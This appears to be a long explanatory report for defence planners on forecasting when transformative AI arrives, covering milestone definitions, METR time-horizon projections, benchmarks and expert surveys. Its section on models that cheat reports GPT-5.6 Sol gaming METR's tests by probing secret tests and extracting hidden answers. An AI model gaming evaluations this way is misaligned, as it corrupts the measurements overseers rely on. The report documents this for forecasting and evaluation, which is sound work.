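# Forecasting when transformative AI will arrive, and how defence planners can hedge

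## What an AI timeline forecasts and why defence planners use one

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually one at which machines could do most of the work people are now paid to do. Defence planners use timelines because a ministry has to commit money and people well before it knows when it will need them. Research programmes take years to mature, specialists need long training, and computing sites are slow to procure and build, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

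Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, said in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. RAND (2025), an American policy research organisation writing with the Centre for Future Generations, gave 2030 to 2040, or possibly earlier, as a plausible window for human-level AI. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gave 2050, assuming such AI arrives before 2100.

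This spread in forecasts comes partly from real disagreement about AI and partly from people forecasting different events. A planner can sort out which event each forecast refers to before weighing any evidence.

### The milestones

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society are as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined it in roughly those terms in 2016, and modellers have since often defined it in measurable terms, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Because the definition concerns AI's effects, a highly capable system that sits unused in a laboratory does not meet it.

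People differ widely on how capable an AI must be to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). RAND's window of 2030 to 2040 is for systems that match or exceed humans at *most* economically useful cognitive work. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were forecasting something much harder, AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. That difference alone could explain a good part of the gap between the two forecasts.

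The term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) comes from the longest-running survey of AI researchers, which the research project AI Impacts has repeated since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the survey's definition, under which HLMI arrives when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The questionnaire also has a question on full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

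In the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the researchers' 50% date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Occupations consist of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close together. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 and could not explain it. The word "occupation" may make people think of physical work, or respondents may answer about adoption despite the instruction. The label HLMI also means different things in different surveys. In the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), it meant doing over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

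The automated coder is a much narrower milestone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the term for the point when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such a system could exist while AI was still poor at most other jobs. Forecasters care about it because AI companies do their research largely in software, so an automated coder might make the later milestones arrive sooner.

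### Existence, deployment, transformation

Even with an agreed definition, "when will AGI arrive?" has at least three answers. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. Capability existence is when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment is when people have built the ability into widely used products or workflows. Societal transformation begins once the effects are measurable at scale in productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics.

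In their example, a researcher forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist forecasts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because a laboratory could have AGI in 2030 and firms could then spend fifteen years reorganising their work around it before employment figures changed. A planner who averages the two dates gets about 2037, when neither forecaster expects anything in particular to happen.

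No one knows how long the gaps between stages will be. When American factories electrified, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. Sarma and colleagues warn against applying that figure to AI because software spreads through the cloud almost at once, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and a capable enough system might help with its own roll-out.

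For a military threat, capability existence is usually the stage to watch. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre of RAND (2025) asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. An attacker with such a system might find and exploit an enemy's cyber weaknesses before the enemy had adopted any such system.

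Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether AGI exists, because benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) cover narrow tasks and a company may have reasons to hold a system back. A dangerous ability in one field, such as cyber operations, may also emerge well before AGI under any definition. An AGI date is therefore a poor guide to when the first serious threat will appear, and planners who rely on it will tend to expect that threat too late.

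What officials are willing to do also depends on how decisive they think the mere existence of AGI would be. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* on a series of RAND exercises in which participants responded to a crisis over AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the US government's normal processes.

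A force's own use of AI depends on deployment, which requires computing power, suitable networks and operators who have had time to experiment. Mitre strongly recommended all three to the Senate subcommittee. The slower kind of threat also depends on deployment, since it involves rival militaries adopting AGI at scale and upsetting old balances, such as the one between forces that hide and forces that search. A ministry can therefore face an AI-enabled attack years before its own units have anything comparable in service, even if both sides could in principle obtain the same model.

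Transformation is the relevant stage for economic effects. Sarma and colleagues think that labour and education policy can respond to changes in employment and wages as they appear, but that governments must build the capacity to respond, such as retraining programmes, in advance. For defence planners, these effects probably matter most for recruitment and the tax base, where problems develop more slowly than a cyber attack.

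### Why the median is a poor planning date

A properly stated timeline is a probability distribution, which divides 100% of the probability among the possible arrival dates and the possibility that transformative AI never arrives. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. The mode is the single most likely date. The tails are the low-probability ranges at either end, and in AI timelines the late tail is very long.

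Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI soon. Kokotajlo has published a probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's own distribution, for AI powerful enough to transform the world, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of three to a hundred years away.

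Ord complains that almost anyone who hears "four years" will take it to mean between three and five, which is not what Kokotajlo means. Ord also thinks that some people who disagree publicly about timelines are describing different parts of the same probability distribution. Both "it could happen within a few years" and "it will more likely take ten or twenty" are true on his own distribution.

For a planner there is a further problem with the median, and a little arithmetic brings it out. Suppose that each year of being ready too early costs an amount *a* (idle equipment, staff with nothing to do) and each year of being ready too late costs *b*. Let *F(d)* be the probability that AGI arrives by date *d*. Putting readiness off from *d* by a year saves *a* if AGI has not yet come, and costs another *b* if it has. The cheapest date on average is the one at which these balance:

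$$b \, F(d) = a \, (1 - F(d)), \quad \text{so} \quad F(d) = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If the two costs are equal, *F(d)* is one half and the planner should aim for the median. Defence planners would rarely accept that the costs are equal. Assume, for illustration, that being a year late costs nine times as much as being a year early. Then *F(d)* is 10%, and the planner should aim for the date by which the forecaster sees a one-in-ten chance of arrival. That date is 2027 for Kokotajlo and about 2029 for Ord, a gap of only about two years even though their medians are eight years apart (the two are not timing quite the same milestone). A large disagreement over the median can therefore make little difference to what a ministry should do.

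This is a toy model. Costs do not grow in straight lines, and military lead times are so long that many measures a ministry starts today could not be ready by 2027 at any price. But the lesson about early tails does not depend on the exact ratio.

Planners need to convert a conditional forecast into an unconditional one before using it. The Forecasting Research Institute's figure of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the panel's median probability for that was 80%. Someone who held both views would give a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so their unconditional median would be later than 2050. Quoting 2050 without the condition makes the experts sound more confident of AGI than they are.

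The HLMI question is also conditional, because respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A large war that cut off the supply of advanced chips would arguably break that assumption, and considering such wars is part of a defence planner's job.

### Forecast, scenario and plan

A forecast attaches probabilities to outcomes. A scenario is a consistent account of one possible future, which may be improbable. A plan is a set of commitments about who does what, by when, and with whose money.

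People mix these up. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, tells a detailed story of AI automating its own research. In a footnote, they explain that the story depicts something like their mode and that their median date for AGI is somewhat later. Many news outlets still reported it as a precise prediction. Forethought warns in its essay that once the named year passes uneventfully, the public may dismiss both the people who mentioned it and the risk they were describing.

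Planners can reasonably prepare for a scenario they think unlikely. Ministries prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and Sarma and colleagues want them to treat AGI in the same way, by choosing scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to cope with. This is a sound way to choose which contingencies to plan for, but a ministry also needs at least rough probabilities to decide how much to spend on each. Sarma and colleagues partly concede this when they note that the appeal to catastrophic risk, pushed to extremes, can justify almost any amount of precaution.

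### RAND's report of April 2026

Their report is the fullest attempt so far to connect AGI forecasting with national security planning. They review the forecasting methods, assess how far decision-makers can trust them, and draw out the implications for strategy, but do not endorse a date. They write mainly for the US government and use only public material, much of it from blogs and online forums, because most of this literature appears there. They do not claim that their review is systematic.

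Unusually, language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the text from the lead researcher's outlines. The human authors reviewed, fact-checked and revised it over many rounds. They found faults in the drafts, including citations to papers that do not exist and passages that conflated distinct concepts. Each co-author then went through every reference.

RAND's summary makes at least one mistake: it describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's respondents were explicitly told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The mistake doesn't affect the three stages, but it is a reason to take the framework from RAND and the numbers from the original studies.

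Two limits in the report's scope matter more for defence. The report does not compare AI capabilities between countries, so a planner cannot use it to judge whether an adversary will develop transformative AI first. It also largely assumes that present rates of investment and progress continue in some form, and does not examine what a long stagnation would look like. A ministry that hedges only against early arrival would be unprepared for such a stagnation.

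### One milestone, four periods

From here on, AGI means AI that does nearly all remote cognitive work at expert level and at competitive cost. Remote work is whatever a person could do through a computer, so the definition does not require robots. The arrival date is when such a system first exists anywhere, because a threat can begin then. Deployment and transformation come later, after delays that planners have to estimate separately.

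Four timing scenarios divide up the calendar. Their boundaries are a convention, and the time left counts from October 2026.

| Scenario | AGI first exists | Time left to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Early | by the end of 2028 | at most about 2¼ years |
| Middle | 2029 to 2035 | about 2¼ to 9¼ years |
| Late | 2036 to 2050 | about 9¼ to 24¼ years |
| Very late | after 2050, or never | more than 24 years |

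Kokotajlo's milestone is close enough to this one for a rough comparison. He gives the early scenario about a 27% chance and the very late one more than 10%, so even the forecast of someone known for short timelines doesn't justify planners ignoring either scenario.

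## Projecting a date from measured trends

A forecaster can project a date by measuring an AI capability, working out how fast it is improving, and extending the trend to a level that matters. Most people who do this start from the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. Horizons have grown regularly enough that projecting a date takes only simple arithmetic. On METR's figures, AI would reach tasks of a full work-year between late 2027 and early 2030.

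Those dates are for software tasks that a computer can grade, at a 50% success rate. Getting from them to a date for AGI takes several more steps, most of which push the date later by amounts that nobody has measured well.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a clear goal and a program to score the result. The easiest tasks, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take a person a few seconds. One task that takes about an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to write custom code for graphics chips that makes a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

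METR then times skilled people, whom it pays to do the tasks with the same instructions as the AI. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who completed it successfully, or a researcher's estimate where METR has no usable times. The people know the field but not the project, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who works on the code every day.

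Each AI model attempts every task several times, inside software that lets it run commands and see the results, and METR records how often it succeeds. Models nearly always manage the very short tasks and mostly fail the very long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and METR chooses *h* and *β* to match the results as closely as possible. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

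$$h_{80} = h \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The number *β* measures how steeply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with a shallow curve has an 80% horizon far shorter than its 50% horizon. In the original study, the 80% horizons were about five times shorter.

Finally, METR plots the horizon of each leading model against its release date. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, and the slope gives the doubling time.

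A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the odds on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks near that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new measurements.

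### The date calculation

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the wait until it reaches a target is

$$\text{time to target} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target horizon}}{\text{present horizon}}\right)$$

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a reasonable starting point. In a March 2026 post on its statistical methods, METR (2026) put the model's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. More capable models have come out since, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

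Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as 167 hours, and a year of work is about 2,000 hours. Starting from 12 hours, it takes 3.8 doublings to reach a month of work and 7.4 to reach a year.

The doubling time is harder to choose. When METR (2026) released an enlarged set of 228 tasks in January, it calculated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Four months, or 122 days, is also widely used. METR had already suggested it as a possible recent pace in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

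| Doubling time | Origin | Work-month (167 hours) | Work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's fit since 2024 | January 2027 | late 2027 |
| 122 days | the common figure of four months | May 2027 | mid-2028 |
| 196 days | METR's fit since 2019 | February 2028 | early 2030 |

The fits of 89 and 196 days use the same recent data but start at different dates. To choose between them, a forecaster has to judge how much of the past resembles the next few years, and can't determine that from the data. Someone who thinks AI development changed for good in 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length, will take the shorter figure, while someone who thinks the recent speed is temporary will take the longer one.

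Both fits also predate 3 March 2026, when METR removed a penalty term from its calculation that had made the curves slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. A 20% fall is about a third of a doubling, so the corrected doubling times would probably be longer by days rather than weeks. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 already includes the correction.

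In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues used the same method to project that AI would reach a work-month between late 2028 and early 2031. The table puts it between January 2027 and February 2028. About a year of extra data made the projected dates two or three years earlier, which is a good reason not to quote any of them to the month.

### Too few long tasks

Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of those and estimated how long the other 26 take. None of the tasks takes longer than 30 hours, so projecting the trend to a work-year extends it to tasks more than sixty times longer than any in the set.

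The shortage already makes it hard to say where the best models stand. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66. With a doubling time of four months, models would reach a horizon of one work-year in December 2028 if the low end is right and in September 2027 if the high end is. A few tasks can change the estimate a lot. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because of a few research-engineering problems on which the model had done unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

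These errors shift the date less than one might expect, because the formula takes the logarithm of the horizon. Starting from 7 hours instead of 12 delays the date by only about three months. An error in the doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings, but the doubling time seems to be the more robust of the two numbers. A blogger writing as ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons changed by up to a factor of 2.3, while the doubling times changed by less than 10%. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

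Projecting a date from the doubling time treats each doubling as an equal step, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that this is wrong for part of the range. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models crossed that easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so any trend fitted to those years makes the doubling time look too short.

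One can check how much this matters by looking only at later models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year later, which implies a doubling roughly every three months, or every four using the 7-hour figure from private tasks. Two noisy points are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that progress slowed after the easy stretch.

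### Models that cheat

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than it had with any public model tested using the same set-up. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

The horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270 depending on how METR scores those attempts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Presumably the low figure counts cheating as failure and the high one counts it as success. The two are 4.6 doublings apart, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR does not consider either figure a reliable measure of what the model can do.

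Unlike ordinary measurement error, the error from cheating would remain even if METR collected more results. A model that finds a flaw in the test has shown some skill, but not the skill METR wanted to measure. If models cheat more as they improve, the newest points on the chart will be the least reliable, and forecasters need those points most.

METR has been changing its methods in response. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks chosen for their bearing on AI research, including a low-budget contest to train a small language model quickly. On 20 November it published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new collection includes far longer and more open-ended tasks than the old one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable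 Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, for example, its staff found none of the tests useful.

### What a higher success rate does to the date

Critics of the METR chart, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, object that a system that fails half the time is too unreliable for most jobs. This is partly addressed by METR's finding that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so requiring higher reliability delays the projected date without changing the slope of the trend.

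Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% adds a fairly short delay of seven to twelve months. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as 4 hours in early 2026. A work-year is nine doublings longer, so the three doubling times give dates of mid-2028, spring 2029 and early 2031.

But an 80% success rate is still too low for much of what armed forces do. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The fitted curve does allow a rough estimate. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, its 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than its 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then reach 99% only on tasks of three or four minutes. Raising its 99% horizon to 12 hours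 would take 7.7 doublings, or more than two and a half years at four months each.

That figure shouldn't be relied on much, because METR's curve fits badly at high success rates. Models sometimes fail tasks that ought to be trivial, which makes the whole curve shallower. When METR recalculated as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled. Still, a planner who needs near-certain performance should expect to wait years longer than one who can check the output and discard failures. Someone looking for weaknesses in an enemy's network can often check and discard in this way, so a 50% horizon may indicate the threat fairly well, but it may be a poor guide to when a ministry can trust AI with its own logistics.

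### From test tasks to real work

AGI, as defined earlier, must be able to do nearly all remote cognitive work. METR's tasks cover a small and unusually tidy part of that work. Lee notes that workplace tasks depend on one another and on other people, that the goal may change halfway through, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

Kwa and colleagues at METR rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy ones. METR also compared fields and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a field's horizon is 100 times shorter than software's and grows equally fast, it will reach a given length 6.6 doublings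 later, which is a bit over two years at four months per doubling.

Familiarity with the particular project also affects how long a task takes. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At that ratio, a task that takes an outsider 12 hours would take an insider roughly 40 minutes to two and a half hours.

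Better evidence has recently come from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate depended heavily on the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

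Naam used these figures and a similar chart from Google to argue against extrapolating METR's trend at all. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for impossible requests and broken tools. Estimates based on METR's data are 33 times longer than that figure, and Naam finds that the gap is growing.

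Naam is right that nobody should read a METR horizon as the length of job one can give an AI at work. But part of the gap is a difference in units. He accepts that an expert may be up to ten times faster than METR's outsiders, which would leave a factor of about three to explain.

His claim about slow growth matters more for dates, but OpenAI's figures only partly support it. In October its agents succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours (35%) than they had in March on tasks half as long (23%). The length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is at least close to METR's long-run pace. But Naam finds that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. Agents seem to be getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming dependable on short ones. If so, METR's finding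 that the 50% and 80% horizons grow together doesn't hold for real work.

From Naam's 16 minutes in October 2026, a work-year is almost 13 doublings away. The three doubling times put it in late 2029, early 2031 or autumn 2033, or later if real-work horizons grow more slowly than METR's. All three dates fall in the middle scenario, whereas two of the three dates for the test tasks at 50% fell in the early one (by the end of 2028).

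The 2,000-hour target is an assumption. Few jobs contain a single task that takes a year and can't be split up. If a work-month is enough for AGI, the projected dates are ten months to two years earlier. The method can't give a date if AGI needs abilities that no time horizon measures, such as learning on the job.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and saturated benchmarks

The research institute Epoch AI publishes an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model, so researchers can compare models that have no benchmarks in common, including many that METR has not measured. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

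Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Fourteen points a year is then 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, which is close to the figure of 122 days. This check is weaker than it looks, because the rule was derived from models that METR had already measured. The index also cannot give an AGI date by itself, since no one knows what score AGI would have. It is most useful for detecting changes in the pace of progress. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the faster pace that began on the index in 2024 was still holding in October 2026.

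Single benchmarks have fallen much faster than a steady climb in the index might suggest. On FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems, the best score went from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026, by Todd's account. On Tier 4, its hardest section, the best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

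ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that people can solve completely, stayed hard for AI models for an even shorter time. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded a best score of 0.5% at its release in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model. On the same day it scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own memory-management features, so the score depends a good deal on the software around the model.

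Steady progress can produce jumps like these. Success on a benchmark tends to follow an S-shaped curve much like METR's, which is nearly flat at the bottom and steep in the middle. Todd admits that in his own forecasts he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A model that scores 5% on a new test may therefore be a year from a nearly perfect score, and a planner who reads 5% as "hardly started" will be unprepared.

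Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate (scores become too high to separate good models from better ones) within two years of release. Forecasters can sometimes predict when a particular test will saturate, but that date is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive, because test designers prefer problems with answers that a computer can check, and AI companies can train most easily on such problems. Once a test saturates, it no longer measures the speed of progress, and forecasters have to start again with a new test that has no history of scores.

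### What could bend the line

All these projections assume that whatever has driven progress will continue to drive it. Sarma and colleagues regard trends in computing power as among the more reliable inputs to a forecast, because they follow from the economics of hardware and from investments companies have already made. Chips and power stations also take time to build, so a shortage may be visible before it slows progress in the models.

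One argument for a slowdown is that companies cannot keep raising the share of their computing power that goes to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, puts recent growth in the horizon at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning. While it used a small share of a company's computing power, the company could multiply that share cheaply. Once the share is large, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total computing power. The argument is sensible, but Todd's finding that the faster trend was intact in October 2026 suggests that this limit had not yet begun to slow growth.

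Suppose, for illustration, that a limit on chips or power takes hold at the end of 2027 and the doubling time rises from 122 days to 244. The projected date for AI to complete work-year-long tasks with 50% success on METR's test tasks then moves from July 2028 to February 2029, a delay of seven months. For 80% success on real tasks, the date moves from early 2031 to early 2034. The limit has little effect on a date only a few doublings later, but the delay grows with each further doubling. A war that cut off the supply of advanced chips would work in the same way, so planners would be wrong to count on one to rule out the early scenario.

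Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes months to become clear, as with choosing a research direction. Companies could therefore run short of training data in the form of checkable tasks that resemble the rest of cognitive work. If they did, time horizons on software tests could keep doubling while AGI came no closer.

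Progress could also accelerate if AI speeds up AI research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that progress at Anthropic was already very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly thanks to AI. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the key evidence because Anthropic redacted it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending on research explains much of the acceleration. In that case, the acceleration would last only as long as spending keeps growing.

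The time horizon ignores running costs, since METR counts a success the same however much the AI cost to run. METR has since proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person produce the same improvement for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent about $2,500 of labour on each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run, and only two of them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real improvements, of about 1% and 1.5%. AI produced more improvement for the money than people only on budgets below a threshold, which ranged from nothing to $3,300 depending on the model. METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and one contest is weak evidence, but the pattern fits its earlier tests, in which agents did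 well on small budgets and fell behind people on large ones.

OpenAI's spending shows that agents can be worth having long before they are cheap. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026 at list prices, twice the cost of an eight-hour day at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for human labour. That may be excellent value to a company racing to build its next model. A ministry that wanted the same help for thousands of analysts would need prices to fall as well as the time horizon to grow, and METR's doubling times don't predict when prices will fall.

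## Gathering and combining expert forecasts

Trend projections leave out factors nobody has measured, such as how fast prices will fall or how well AI will handle messy work. To account for these, planners usually ask people who know the field for a date. Most of the dates in circulation come from surveys of AI researchers, a standing panel of experts, the forecasting website Metaculus and the heads of AI companies. They range from the next year or two to 2098, and much of that spread reflects who answered and how the organisers worded the question.

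### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked published AI researchers four times when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the milestone that covers every task. In 2016 they gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, and in 2022 by about 2060. That date then moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the December 2024 survey. Portfolio calculates that the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years.

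The number of respondents rose from 352 in 2016 to 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, then fell to 1,580, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In 2023 the organisers began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two. Some of that year's 13-year shift may therefore reflect who responded, although the wider pool's answers about existential risk were similar to the old pool's. An older poll also gives some reason to doubt that forecasts have moved steadily earlier. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a 50% date between 2040 and 2050 from a different group of experts, and the latest round's 2042 falls inside that range.

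To avoid hearing only from enthusiasts, the survey organisers write to every author whose address they can find, keep the invitation vague, pay respondents and send many reminders, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in the latest round. People with a first degree from Asia responded less often than average and expected HLMI earlier, so a fully representative sample would probably give a slightly earlier date.

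Researchers at the leading AI companies are a bigger gap in the survey. The organisers think it under-represents them because their employers now publish less at the venues it draws on. A survey by Anthropic, reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of what they might have answered. It found that 91% of the company's staff, but only 39% of US adults, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The staff know more about the newest models, but people who expect fast progress are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

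Few of AI Impacts' respondents have studied the subject. Only about 10% said in 2023 that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest, and AI Impacts itself wants readers to treat the dates as rough estimates. The newest answers are also nearly two years old, from before time horizons grew so quickly in 2025 and 2026. The same people would probably give an earlier date today.

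### How the wording moves the date

The unexplained gap between the forecast dates for machines being able to do every task (HLMI) and every occupation (full automation of labour) was even wider in the 2023 round than in the latest one. The 50% dates were 2047 and 2116, 69 years apart. AI Impacts assigns respondents to questions at random, so sceptics can't have ended up mainly in one group. Most of the gap must come from the wording and context of the questions.

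Smaller changes to a question also affect forecasts. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year by which a milestone has a given probability of arriving, and others for the probability that it arrives by a given year. Both versions should give the same curve, but Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and combine the curves into one. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. The published estimate of 2047 is the year in which the combined curve passes 50%, so it isn't necessarily a date that a typical respondent had in mind.

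The question's wording matters much less at the early end of the forecasts. Grace and colleagues put the 10% date at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation, a gap of ten years, compared with 69 years between the median dates. Wording is therefore less of a problem for a planner who prepares for an early date than for one who plans around the median.

### The expert panel and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts (AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers and economists) and superforecasters, who are selected for their record of accurate forecasts. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked them about AGI. The experts gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. If it does arrive by then, their median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of arrival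 before 2100, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

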